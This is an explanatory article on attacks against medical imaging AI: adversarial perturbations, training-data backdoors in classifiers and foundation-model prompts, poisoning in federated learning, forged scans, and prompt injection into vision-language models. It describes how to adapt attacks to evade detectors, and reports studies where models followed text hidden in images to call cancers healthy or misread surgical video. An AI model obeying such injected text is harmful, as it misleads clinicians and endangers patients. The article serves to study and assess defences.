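A clinician who compared the altered X-rays with the originals found that the diagnosis stayed the same in 95.9% of cases for the single-condition classifier, but in only 73.8% for the multi-condition one. In about a quarter of the multi-condition cases, the alteration changed the clinician's diagnosis, so the classifier's new answer may have been right. Attacks on machine translation have the same problem when an edit changes the source sentence's meaning.

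Pal and colleagues present their diffusion attack as stronger than PGD, but their version of PGD was surprisingly weak. On one unprotected classifier, it lowered the AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745. The 2018 PGD attack had reduced the AUROC to 0 on all three tasks, meaning every diseased image scored below every healthy one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that diffusion is more powerful. Diffusion's advantage is that the altered images look more natural.

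### From the test set to the clinic

In most of these experiments, the attacker has the model's parameters. That is realistic if the developer has published them or the attacker works for the developer. It is much less realistic for a doctor who uploads photographs to an insurer's server. The doctor would need to submit many test images, or design the change using a different model and rely on it fooling the insurer's model too.

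*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of transfer, tested seven networks on four medical datasets. Attacks transferred among the four convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, succeeded 53% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. Attacks transferred among the three transformers succeeded 85% to 100% of the time.

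These rates are weak evidence, because the networks had learned from everyday photographs and the researchers used them on medical images without further training. The researchers counted a wrong answer after the attack as a success, but a model guessing at random among nine kinds of tissue would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack.

This problem may also explain why the perturbation's size made little difference. When the limit rose from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate of transferred attacks on the convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. Curl and colleagues also found almost no correlation between success and three measures of how much the attack had changed the image. They conclude that success rates alone give an incomplete picture and that researchers should report image quality as well. The advice is sensible, but networks that were already wrong before the attack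 would have produced the same results. The 2018 experiment is still the better guide to transfer because its models had learned to diagnose.

The attacker also has to get the altered pixels to the model. A dermatologist can edit a photograph before uploading it. A CT scanner computes its images from X-ray measurements, so an attacker would normally have to alter the finished image. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*. Their model looks for faint cylinders in scans of a plastic test object, which helps hospitals choose the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image.

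Hospital software may process the image further before a model receives it, and rounding can erase the smallest changes. The one-step attack on the CT model became effective at perturbations of about 0.002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is half a brightness step in a file with 256 levels, and saving the scan in such a file could erase it. CT files usually store thousands of levels, so the change would survive there.

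An attacker's change can survive when the software shrinks the image. If each pixel of the small version is the average of a block in the original, the attacker can change every pixel in the block by the same amount, and the average shifts by that amount too. The attacker has to know which resizing method the software uses.

Pal and colleagues found that JPEG compression barely helped against these attacks, even though it discards fine detail. For a classifier with an AUROC of 0.799 on unaltered X-rays, compression raised the figure from 0.496 to 0.533 under PGD and from 0.444 to 0.465 under the diffusion attack. Smoothing the image helped even less. The researchers hadn't designed either attack to survive compression, so compression might not help at all against one designed to do so.

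The small size of the public test images matters more. Mouton and colleagues used pictures of only 1,024 pixels (32 × 32), from which no radiologist would make a diagnosis. Zhou's mammograms had 2.4 million pixels even after the researchers shrank them. An attacker can combine more small changes in an image with more pixels, so a defence that works on tiny images may do worse on full-sized ones. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends at higher resolution but haven't tested this.

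A clinic might not need to worry about the worst possible change. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes measuring the probability that a model's answer stays correct under a random change of a realistic kind. A network that classified 90.7% of unaltered tissue images correctly scored only 40.2% on this measure for motion blur. The simple program at the start of this section would do very well on this measure, because random changes hardly move its score, but it would still fail against an attacker.

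The appropriate measure depends on where the images come from. Blur is the more urgent problem for a hospital with an ageing camera and no reason to suspect its staff. An insurer that pays according to the model's output has to consider the worst case, because a dishonest claimant will look for it.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training has the strongest evidence of any defence against small perturbations. Researchers have used so many different networks, images and perturbation limits that their results are hard to compare, so the *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) set up a common benchmark.

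Mouton and colleagues trained their models to minimise the sum of two quantities. The first is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the model's probabilities change when PGD alters the image, and the researchers gave it five times the weight. They then tested the models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and allowed each pixel to change by 4/255. Ordinary models classified at most 0.04% of the attacked images correctly. The adversarially trained ones did far better:

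| Accuracy of adversarially trained models in % | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.1 | 57.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| Retinal scans | 72.6 | 59.0 |
| Organs in CT images | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8 | 64.8 |

The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered images by between 2 and 12 percentage points. The ordinary model had reached, for example, 88.6% on tissue slides and 82.9% on retinal scans. Training also took about ten times as much computation. Since there is no confirmed attack on a clinical model, a clinic that accepted this loss would be making more mistakes on ordinary images to guard against attacks that may never happen.

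Adversarial training looks more worthwhile if the clinic's images vary in quality. When the researchers blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, it raised accuracy from 25% to 46% on tissue slides and from 28% to 61% on retinal scans. It helped on four of the five datasets. However, developers might get some of this benefit more easily by training an ordinary model on degraded images, which the study didn't try.

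Balli and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer. They report that adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 7%, and that the model found the cylinders as well as before.

This result is encouraging, but detecting a faint cylinder in a block of plastic is an easy case because it lacks the variety of tumours in patients. The Carlini–Wagner attack may also have been weaker than it should have been. Before the defence, the one-step attack had succeeded up to 75% of the time with changes that the researchers describe as imperceptible. A repeated search like Carlini–Wagner would normally do at least as well as a single step, so its 52% success rate suggests that it wasn't well adapted to this model. After the training, the one-step attack still succeeded about 60% of the time with larger changes.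 Balli and colleagues didn't test PGD or AutoAttack.

They also found that the program had to create new attacks throughout training. Retraining the model on attacked images prepared in advance brought no gain, because it didn't address the weaknesses of the retrained model. This may partly explain why adversarial training was less effective for Pal and colleagues, who added ready-made attacked images to the training set. Even their strongest version raised the AUROC under the diffusion attack only from 0.44 to 0.54.

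### Detecting an attacked image

A detector leaves the diagnostic model as it is and tries to recognise altered images before anyone relies on the answer. Ma and colleagues found this surprisingly easy. Their detectors use the values that the diagnostic network computes internally for each image. One method measures how close these values lie to those of training images with the same diagnosis. Another, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), uses the distances r₁ to rₙ from the image to its n nearest neighbours:

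LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / rₙ))

If an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.4. If a second image's neighbours are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, its LID is about 19. The second image's neighbours are all at similar distances, which is typical of attacked images.

Ma and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values to detect attacked images. Its AUROC was above 0.98 against every attack they tested, so it almost always rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one. The researchers think this works because the attacks change large areas outside the diseased part of the image, which leaves recognisable traces in those values.

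But the four attacks they used, including FGSM and PGD, try only to change the diagnosis. An adaptive attacker would also try to keep the detector quiet. If D(x′) is the detector's suspicion score, he can search for the image that maximises

L(x′, y) − λ × D(x′)

where λ determines how much weight he gives to staying hidden. He needs the detector's gradient for this, or that of a good copy.

Detectors have a poor record against such attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors, including one based on distance to the training images, mostly by changing what the attack optimised. By 2021, researchers had adapted the idea to medicine in *A hierarchical feature constraint to camouflage medical adversarial attacks*. Other kinds of defence have fared little better. Finlayson and colleagues note that a 2018 analysis quickly broke a series of promising ones, and Tramèr and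 colleagues later defeated 13 more.

Defences against adversarial attacks need repeated replacement, and hospitals are badly placed to keep up because they are slow to update their systems. In 2013, most still used a disease-coding scheme published in 1978, although a newer edition had been available since 1990.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the model's probability changes. The noise should barely change the answer for a clean image, but in an attacked image it should disrupt the carefully chosen perturbation and move the answer back towards the true diagnosis. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median change, and raises an alarm if this median is more than twice the standard deviation found for clean images.

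The method needs no extra training and little computation. Across three networks, three types of medical image and four attacks, it detected 94.8% of the attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. The 99.8% in the paper's abstract is the best of the 36 combinations, and the worst is 81.7%.

In the paper's conclusion, the researchers list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths, but earlier they say only that an attack that resists noise is difficult to create. They didn't try to build one, so they have no experimental evidence for either claim.

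There is good reason to doubt the stronger one. In the simple program with 50,176 weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the strength used for the average results, would move the score by about 0.07 whether or not someone had attacked the image, so the detector would miss the attack. The detector works on neural networks because an ordinary attack often finds a change that works only in a small region around the altered image, and the noise pushes the image out of that region.

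An attacker could instead look for a larger region of misclassified images. At each step of PGD, they would add several samples of random noise to the image and follow the average gradient, so that the image stays misclassified with or without the noise. The 2018 patches were made with the same kind of averaging, but over positions and rotations. The attacker might need a larger perturbation than usual, and would have to run an experiment to find out how much larger.

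The tests also favoured the detector because the repeated attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. This left the image just past the boundary, where a small disturbance can push it back. An attacker would have good reason to continue. The researchers also left out failed attacks and images that the model had misread from the start. With these included, detection for one network on chest X-rays fell to 86.1%, although missing a failed attack does no harm.

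Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that noise will not reveal a patch, and they reject an older detector because adaptive attacks can defeat it. Their own method should be tested against adaptive attacks too. Until then, the 94.8% applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't bother to adapt, such as people using a ready-made program.

Even against those, false positives would be a burden. If 10 scans in 100,000 were attacked, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 3,000 clean ones. A hospital where a radiologist reads every scan anyway could tolerate that. An insurer that wanted to settle claims without human readers would have to hire some to review the flagged scans.

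## Can a diagnostic model be corrupted through its training images?

In laboratory experiments, an attacker who alters 1% of the training images can choose the diagnosis a model later gives for images that carry a particular mark. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, trained a small neural network to recognise pneumonia on 4,708 chest X-rays. About 47 of these X-rays had a white square of 3 × 3 pixels near one corner and the same false label. The model gave that diagnosis to 98.9% of the test X-rays that had the square and should have received the other diagnosis. On X-rays without the square, the model was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a model trained on clean data.

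This backdoor works because the model is trained to fit every label, including the false ones. In each altered X-ray, the lungs show signs of one diagnosis, but the label gives the other. The square is the one feature these images share, so the easiest way to fit their labels is to associate the square with the false diagnosis. Ordinary X-rays don't contain the square, so this association doesn't affect how the model classifies them.

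The X-rays were only 28 × 28 pixels, so the square covered about 1% of each image. It would be harder to overlook than a similar mark on a full-sized scan.

A specialist who reread the 47 X-rays could find the false labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that *clean-label* attacks avoid this risk. The attacker leaves the labels correct and alters the images so that the model still learns to rely on the trigger.

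### Who could tamper with the data

Developers often start with images from a hospital's archive. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, consider insiders such as radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators the most likely attackers, because their jobs let them add or handle data. A technician could put a small object in the image but usually doesn't write the diagnosis, while an analyst who prepares the finished dataset can change both the image and the diagnosis.

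For large image collections, a program often produces the labels by searching radiologists' reports for disease names. Someone who can edit that program or its output could relabel thousands of images without opening any of them. Developers also download public datasets, and an attacker could offer an altered copy of one.

Many developers adapt a foundation model, which another organisation has already trained on a large collection of medical images and text. An employee of that organisation could plant a backdoor that reaches every hospital using the model. When several hospitals train a model together, any of them could send in corrupted results.

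Abtahi and colleagues describe eight attack scenarios and state that none is a documented incident, and nobody appears to have publicly reported a poisoned model in clinical use. They also argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to corrupt a model, however large the dataset is, but they cite work on language models to support this. None of the imaging experiments described here tests this claim on a million scans.

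The attacker also has to get the trigger into a later image, which takes the same access as an evasion attack. But he doesn't need the model's parameters or a new calculation for each image. For example, a dermatologist could put the same small sticker beside every mole.

### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

A hospital that tests a model before using it will miss a backdoor if none of the test images contains the trigger.

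Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, showed that a diagnostic model can be corrupted through its training images. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. They added a few black pixels, called a trigger, to 40% of the training images and labelled those images with one chosen disease. With a trigger of 3 × 3 pixels, the model gave that disease a probability of at least 0.6 in 99.9% of the X-rays that contained the trigger and came from patients without the disease. Its AUROC on clean X-rays was 0.851, compared with 0.846 for a model trained without the attack.

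The success rate should be compared with the rate on the clean model, which had never learned the trigger. By the same measure, the trigger succeeded 57% of the time on that model, because the model often gave the disease a high probability by mistake. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the rates were 27% for the clean model and 99.8% for the poisoned one. These are the best results from any stage of training. A single black pixel reached 100% at its best stage, but the smallest triggers were much less reliable at other stages.

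Monitoring after installation may not help either, because an attacker who uses the trigger sparingly leaves the hospital's overall figures almost unchanged. When one test image in 1,000 contained the trigger, the AUROC for the whole set was still 0.852. It fell to 0.761 when one in ten did.

### Backdoors in foundation models

Recent research has focused on foundation models, which an attacker can corrupt with far fewer images. The models in these experiments turn an image and the name of each possible diagnosis into lists of numbers, then choose the diagnosis whose list is most similar to the image's. To adapt such a model with little computation, a developer leaves its parameters unchanged and trains only a *prompt*, which here means a short series of learned numbers placed before the name of each diagnosis, not an instruction in ordinary language.

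Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, imagined a hospital that sends a few labelled images to an outside company and gets a prompt back. A dishonest company could train the prompt p and a trigger δ together, looking for the lowest value of

Σ L(x, y; p) + Σ L(x + δ, t; p)

The first sum is the loss on clean images x with their correct diagnoses y, and minimizing it keeps the model accurate. The second sum is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's chosen diagnosis t. The trigger may change each pixel by at most 8/255.

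In one test on slides of bowel tissue, Hanif and colleagues poisoned 8 of 288 images, and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. They give the poisoned share as 5%, but 8 of 288 is 2.8%. The difference matters little in their scenario because the company that runs the training can poison as many images as it likes.

The attack's trigger combines noise with a visible patch of 24 × 24 pixels, so the paper's description of the trigger as imperceptible applies only to the noise. In the same test, the noise alone worked 93.7% of the time, the patch alone 82.8%, and both together 99.9%.

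In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on four foundation models and tried to repair the prompts. The table shows six of their twelve combinations. The researchers used the first two models on chest X-rays and the other two on tissue slides.

| Model and dataset (figures in %) | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Trigger success | Trigger success after repair |
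|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2 | 81.3 | 99.6 | 5.1 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5 | 47.2 | 99.1 | 19.2 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3 | 84.1 | 100.0 | 54.4 |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2 | 63.6 | 99.9 | 30.8 |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8 | 87.8 | 98.2 | 21.2 |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.6 | 90.3 | 82.0 | 66.4 |

The backdoor usually had little effect on accuracy, but MedCLIP's fell by 11 percentage points on the MIMIC X-rays. A hospital that knew what accuracy to expect might have rejected that prompt.

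Developers share prompts online, so Khan and colleagues also tested whether a backdoored prompt works on a different model. When they moved prompts and triggers from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, the attack's success rate was less than 10 percentage points below that of an attack built for BioMedCLIP. The attack became much weaker when they moved prompts and triggers from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. When they moved prompts between PLIP and QuiltNet, the triggers worked nearly as well as before on one dataset, but accuracy on clean images fell substantially, which would give a careful user reason to discard the prompts.

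To repair a prompt, the researchers trained a new one on a small set of trusted images and penalised it for resembling the suspect one. This worked very well in some cases and poorly in others. One likely reason for the poor results is that the repair leaves the foundation model unchanged. The attacker fitted the noise to that model, so the noise may still act as an ordinary adversarial perturbation after the backdoored prompt is replaced. Some of the attack's remaining successes are probably also misdiagnoses that the model would have made without the noise.

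Compressing or blurring the incoming image was usually less effective. JPEG compression lowered the trigger's success on BioMedCLIP's COVID X-rays only from 100% to 88.4%, and it reduced accuracy by 10 points. Khan and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who expected the repair could try to train a trigger that works with many different prompts.

### A trigger spread across the whole image

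A trigger can be spread across an image rather than confined to a mark in one place. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, which capture everything from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases determine most of what a person recognises in the picture.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, hid a trigger in the amplitudes. They took an everyday photograph and mixed its amplitudes Aₜ into those of the medical image A, changing only the broadest waves:

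A′ = (1 − α)A + αAₜ

With α = 0.15, the result looks close to the original, because the phases are unchanged.

For skin disease, the researchers used 25,331 photographs with eight possible diagnoses and poisoned 10% of the training data. The trigger worked 99.5% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell from 86.2% to 85.4%. A plain white patch worked just as well, so the new trigger's advantage here was concealment.

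It made more difference in a program that outlines kidney tumours in CT scans. With 30% of the training data poisoned, the trigger made the program mark 71% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney, compared with 59% for the white patch. In endoscopy videos, where the aim was to make the program mistake image artefacts for instruments, the trigger succeeded only 17% of the time.

These poisoned shares are so large that the attacker would probably have to run the training himself. He would also want to avoid triggering the backdoor by accident. At first, other photographs mixed in the same way triggered it 83% of the time. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 7% by adding training images that contained other photographs but kept their correct labels.

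### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A model can also learn a trigger by accident. X-rays often show a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style varies between hospitals. Suppose 60% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 5% of those from another. A model trained on both sets can reduce its errors by using the letter's style to predict pneumonia, much as Tamang's model used the white square. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that neural networks could identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and that pneumonia models often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

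Testing on images from a new hospital can reveal an accidental shortcut, because the letter no longer predicts the disease there and accuracy falls. The same test misses a backdoor, since the new images don't contain the attacker's trigger.

If a model relies on a marker, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether anyone intended this. An investigator would have to compare the training data with the original scans and reports. Altered pixels or labels would suggest tampering, though a software error could also have changed them.

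An attacker can exploit this uncertainty by choosing a trigger that looks normal in a medical image. Hanif and colleagues designed their patch to resemble the symbols that scans commonly contain. If the model already relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker, the attacker might not need to poison the training images, because he could paste the marker of the hospital with the most pneumonia into a scan.

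### Looking for tampering and triggers

A record of each image's origin, with a digital fingerprint, can reveal changes made to the file after the fingerprint was taken, but not earlier changes or a label that was false from the start.

Rereading a random sample of the images can catch false labels. If 1% are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But ordinary datasets also contain mistakes, so one wrong label is weak evidence of an attack, and a clean-label attack adds no false labels.

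*Saliency maps* colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. In an example from Nwadike and colleagues, the highlighted area moved from the lungs to the breastbone, where they had placed the trigger. A radiologist might find that odd, but only if she looked at the map for a triggered scan and the trigger was somewhere medically irrelevant. Feng and colleagues' trigger has no single location, and their corrupted model's maps looked much like those of a clean model.

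An attacker can also falsify the saliency map. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes backdoors that change the model's answer but still display the original explanation. The researchers demonstrated these on everyday pictures and traffic signs, but a saliency map is still weak evidence that a model is uncorrupted if the attacker has prepared for that check.

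Other defences search for the trigger directly. Neural Cleanse calculates, for each diagnosis, the smallest patch that would turn every image into that diagnosis. If one diagnosis needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor. Neural Cleanse scores this difference and flags the model if the score exceeds 2. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the white patch scored 2.56 and their own trigger, which isn't a patch, scored 1.26, so Neural Cleanse missed their trigger.

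Fine-Pruning removes the parts of a network that respond least to clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. After Fine-Pruning had removed 40% of the units in one layer, the white patch worked less than 10% of the time, but the frequency trigger still worked more than 90% of the time with 80% of the units removed.

A developer who has the training images can check them for poisoned ones. Tamang tested activation clustering, which divides the images with each label into two groups according to the network's internal values and flags the smaller group if it contains at most 35% of those images. On the pneumonia X-rays, this method caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate tested, with no false positives on the clean dataset.

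The detector flagged nothing when Tamang poisoned 10% of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday pictures in ten equal classes. The 5,000 poisoned pictures joined 5,000 genuine ones in the target class, and the detector missed them because half the class is well above its 35% limit. The trigger worked 97.2% of the time. Another method, which looks for unusual variation in the internal values, did little better than chance.

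This weakness could matter for rare diseases, because if a dataset had only 100 genuine examples of a disease, 54 poisoned images would exceed the limit. Nwadike and colleagues also cite attacks that used slightly different triggers to evade both kinds of detector. None of the defences described here has a convincing record against adaptive attacks on medical images.

### When hospitals train a model together

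In *federated learning*, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' images and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator, who combines them. This protects patients' privacy but prevents the coordinator from inspecting the images.

Suppose four hospitals propose changing a parameter by 1, 2, 3 and 94, and the fourth hospital is an attacker. The average is 25, but the median is 2.5. Using the median, or another rule that limits the effect of extreme values, is called robust aggregation.

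Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested such rules on three medical datasets, each divided among four to six hospitals or regions. To withstand one attacker, Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five members, and a rule called Bulyan needs seven, more than any of these datasets had.

Giving larger hospitals more weight can also let one of them control the model. In a collection of skin photographs, one centre held 53.4% of the training images. A median weighted by the number of images always equals that centre's value, so the centre controls the model. When it attacked, rules that used these weights to combine the centres' values lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy to the attack. Robust rules that counted every centre equally lost 2 to 4 points to the attack, plus another 8 to 10 because they no longer had the centre's uncorrupted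 data.

Equal weighting has a drawback even without an attacker, because these rules reduce the influence of any hospital whose updates are unusual. In the heart-disease dataset, that was the Swiss hospital, which had 6% of the training data. The coordinator can't tell whether an update is unusual because the hospital is dishonest or because its patients differ from those at other hospitals.

Malkani studied attacks that make a model generally worse. A backdoor is harder to filter out because it can leave the model's normal behaviour almost unchanged, so the attacker's update may not be extreme. *BackFed* (2025) tested backdoors in federated learning on non-medical images and found that median-type rules couldn't effectively stop an attacker who took part repeatedly. It also found that no robust rule reliably stopped attackers who optimised their triggers. A small group of hospitals may be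 especially exposed to repeated attacks, since the same few members usually take part in every round.

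## Can forged scans or hidden text mislead doctors and models?

An invisible perturbation fools the model but doesn't visibly change the anatomy, so a doctor who looks at the scan can correct the mistake. Human review gives much less protection against a forged scan, which shows false anatomy, such as a tumour the patient doesn't have, and can lead even a careful doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Human review works better against hidden text, which an attacker writes into an image for a language model to read, because any real tumour stays visible to the doctor.

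### Adding and removing lung cancer

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built a program that adds nodules to lung CT scans or removes them. A nodule is a small round growth, and a large one may be cancer. A CT scan consists of hundreds of cross-sections, so a false nodule has to look right in every one it passes through and join up with the surrounding tissue.

The program uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator receives a small cube of a lung scan with the middle blanked out and fills the gap. The discriminator learns to distinguish these filled cubes from real ones. Both improve with training, until the filled cubes are hard to tell from real ones. The researchers trained one generator on cubes with large nodules, so it fills any gap with a nodule. They trained another on cubes with only tiny, harmless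 nodules, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy.

To alter a scan, the program cuts out a cube, uses the generator to replace its centre, adds noise to match the grain of the scan, and pastes the cube back. The rest of the scan is unchanged. The result needs no retouching by hand, so malicious software could do this between the scan and the diagnosis.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans without knowing that 60 had been altered. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the genuine scans. When the program had added nodules, they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings, and when it had removed them, they missed the cancer in 81 of 90, or 90%. The paper's summary figures for removal are higher (94% in one place and 95.8% in another), perhaps because they are based on nodules rather than patients. The radiologists thought that a third of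 the added nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

A screening model that had won a $1 million competition did no better. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed cancer in 26 of the 30 scans from which the program had removed it. Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack fooled this model completely, which slightly overstates their results.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The warning helped somewhat with added nodules but hardly at all with removed ones, which leave nothing suspicious to see. The paper's introduction gives the attack's success rate after the warning as 60% for added nodules and 87% for removed ones, while the results section gives 70% and 90%. Both pairs of figures come from only five scans of each kind. The radiologists also mistook genuine scans for forgeries, so a doctor in a real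 hospital might hesitate to report a suspicion.

Mirsky and colleagues also tried pasting real nodules from other patients into healthy scans. One of the radiologists recognised all ten of these forgeries, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The researchers contrast this with their GAN's near-perfect record against readers who suspected nothing. The GAN's 60% or 70% success rate after readers were warned is a fairer comparison, and it still favours the GAN.

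### Reaching the scan

A forger who isn't the patient or the doctor has to get access to the scan before the radiologist reads it. Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central archive that scanners and radiologists' computers connect to over the hospital network.

With one hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. They could control the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which the hospital sent over its network twice, once unencrypted and once using an encryption protocol, though the images were still readable. Within ten minutes, the researchers had also captured the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

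This shows that an intruder could have altered scans in that hospital, but not how many other hospitals were equally exposed. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its other customers didn't encrypt this traffic either.

### Forgeries from a written description

In 2019, a forger had to train his own networks, but now he can describe the change he wants to a general-purpose image editor. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten such editors to make 60,000 forgeries of chest X-rays, brain MRI images and retinal photographs, half with disease added and half with disease removed. They write that such tampering is "not merely hypothetical", but they list only what it could do and describe no incident. Their forgeries are single flat images, which are easier to make than a consistently altered CT scan.

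Tordjman and colleagues tested whether doctors can recognise images that a model has generated from scratch. Their study, published in *Radiology* in March 2026, used 17 radiologists from six countries. One set of images had 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, half real and half made with ChatGPT. A second set had 110 chest X-rays, half made with RoentGen, a model built to generate chest X-rays. According to Rheumatology Republic's *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists*, the researchers had already discarded fakes with obvious flaws. This made the test harder, though a forger would discard those fakes too.

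At first, the radiologists thought they were rating image quality and giving diagnoses. At the end, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and seven of the 17 said that some images came from AI. Many news reports cite this 41%, which is the share of radiologists, not images. The press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), uses the ambiguous wording "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images". A later article, *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, wrongly reports that the radiologists identified 41% of the synthetic images.

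Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they told real images from fake ones in the ChatGPT set with 75% accuracy on average, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Guessing would give about 50%. On the RoentGen set, the average was 70%. More experienced radiologists did no better than others. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, gives the accuracy of four language models on the ChatGPT set as 85% for GPT-4o, 83% for GPT-5, 59% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The press release gives the lowest score as 57%. GPT-4o missed some of the fakes even though it had generated them.

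The study tested whether people and models could recognise entirely synthetic images, and no patient was harmed. An X-ray of a person who doesn't exist could support a false injury claim, but in a hospital it might not match the patient's build or earlier X-rays. A forger is more likely to succeed by starting with a real X-ray.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using newer image models from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists judged 1,280 fakes and 320 real X-rays, one at a time. They caught 56% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real, healthy X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake.

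Average detection rates can also hide a few very convincing forgeries, and a forger who can make many versions needs only one. In a test described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, 182 radiologists judged 20 synthetic images and 10 real ones. Only 24% of the radiologists correctly classified the most deceptive fake, a head CT.

### Text that a model reads in the image

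A *vision-language model* accepts images as well as text, so it can describe a scan or draft a report. It can also read words in the image and may follow them as instructions. A patient's images often come from an outside clinic, on a disc or through a server, and anyone who handles them on the way could add text.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether inserted instructions could make models report a cancerous organ as healthy. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. They placed the instruction in the written prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. When the instruction was in an image, they used large, faint or tiny letters to vary how visible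 it was. In all, they made 594 attacks on four models.

| Model | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues' attack success rate is roughly the difference between the two columns, for example 67% for GPT-4o. This correction is sensible because the models missed many cancers without any attack. Those misses also show that the models were unfit to diagnose cancer on their own. Every image contained a tumour, so the study couldn't measure whether injected text makes a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

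Faint text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. Placing the instruction in the preceding image was generally less effective than putting it in the prompt or the image to be judged. The researchers tried telling the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and combining the two. None of these defenses helped three of the models. The ethical instruction reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%.

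*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, though not the newest available, on 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies. The tasks included detecting bleeding, polyps and objects left in the body.

| Accuracy in % | No attack | Misleading text in the prompt | On screen at the start | On screen throughout |
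|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 39 | 16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant to the attack than its predecessor and sometimes produced warnings that the on-screen text didn't match the video, but it still got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the false text. The attack worked in both directions. Adding text that falsely indicated bleeding to ten clips that had none cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

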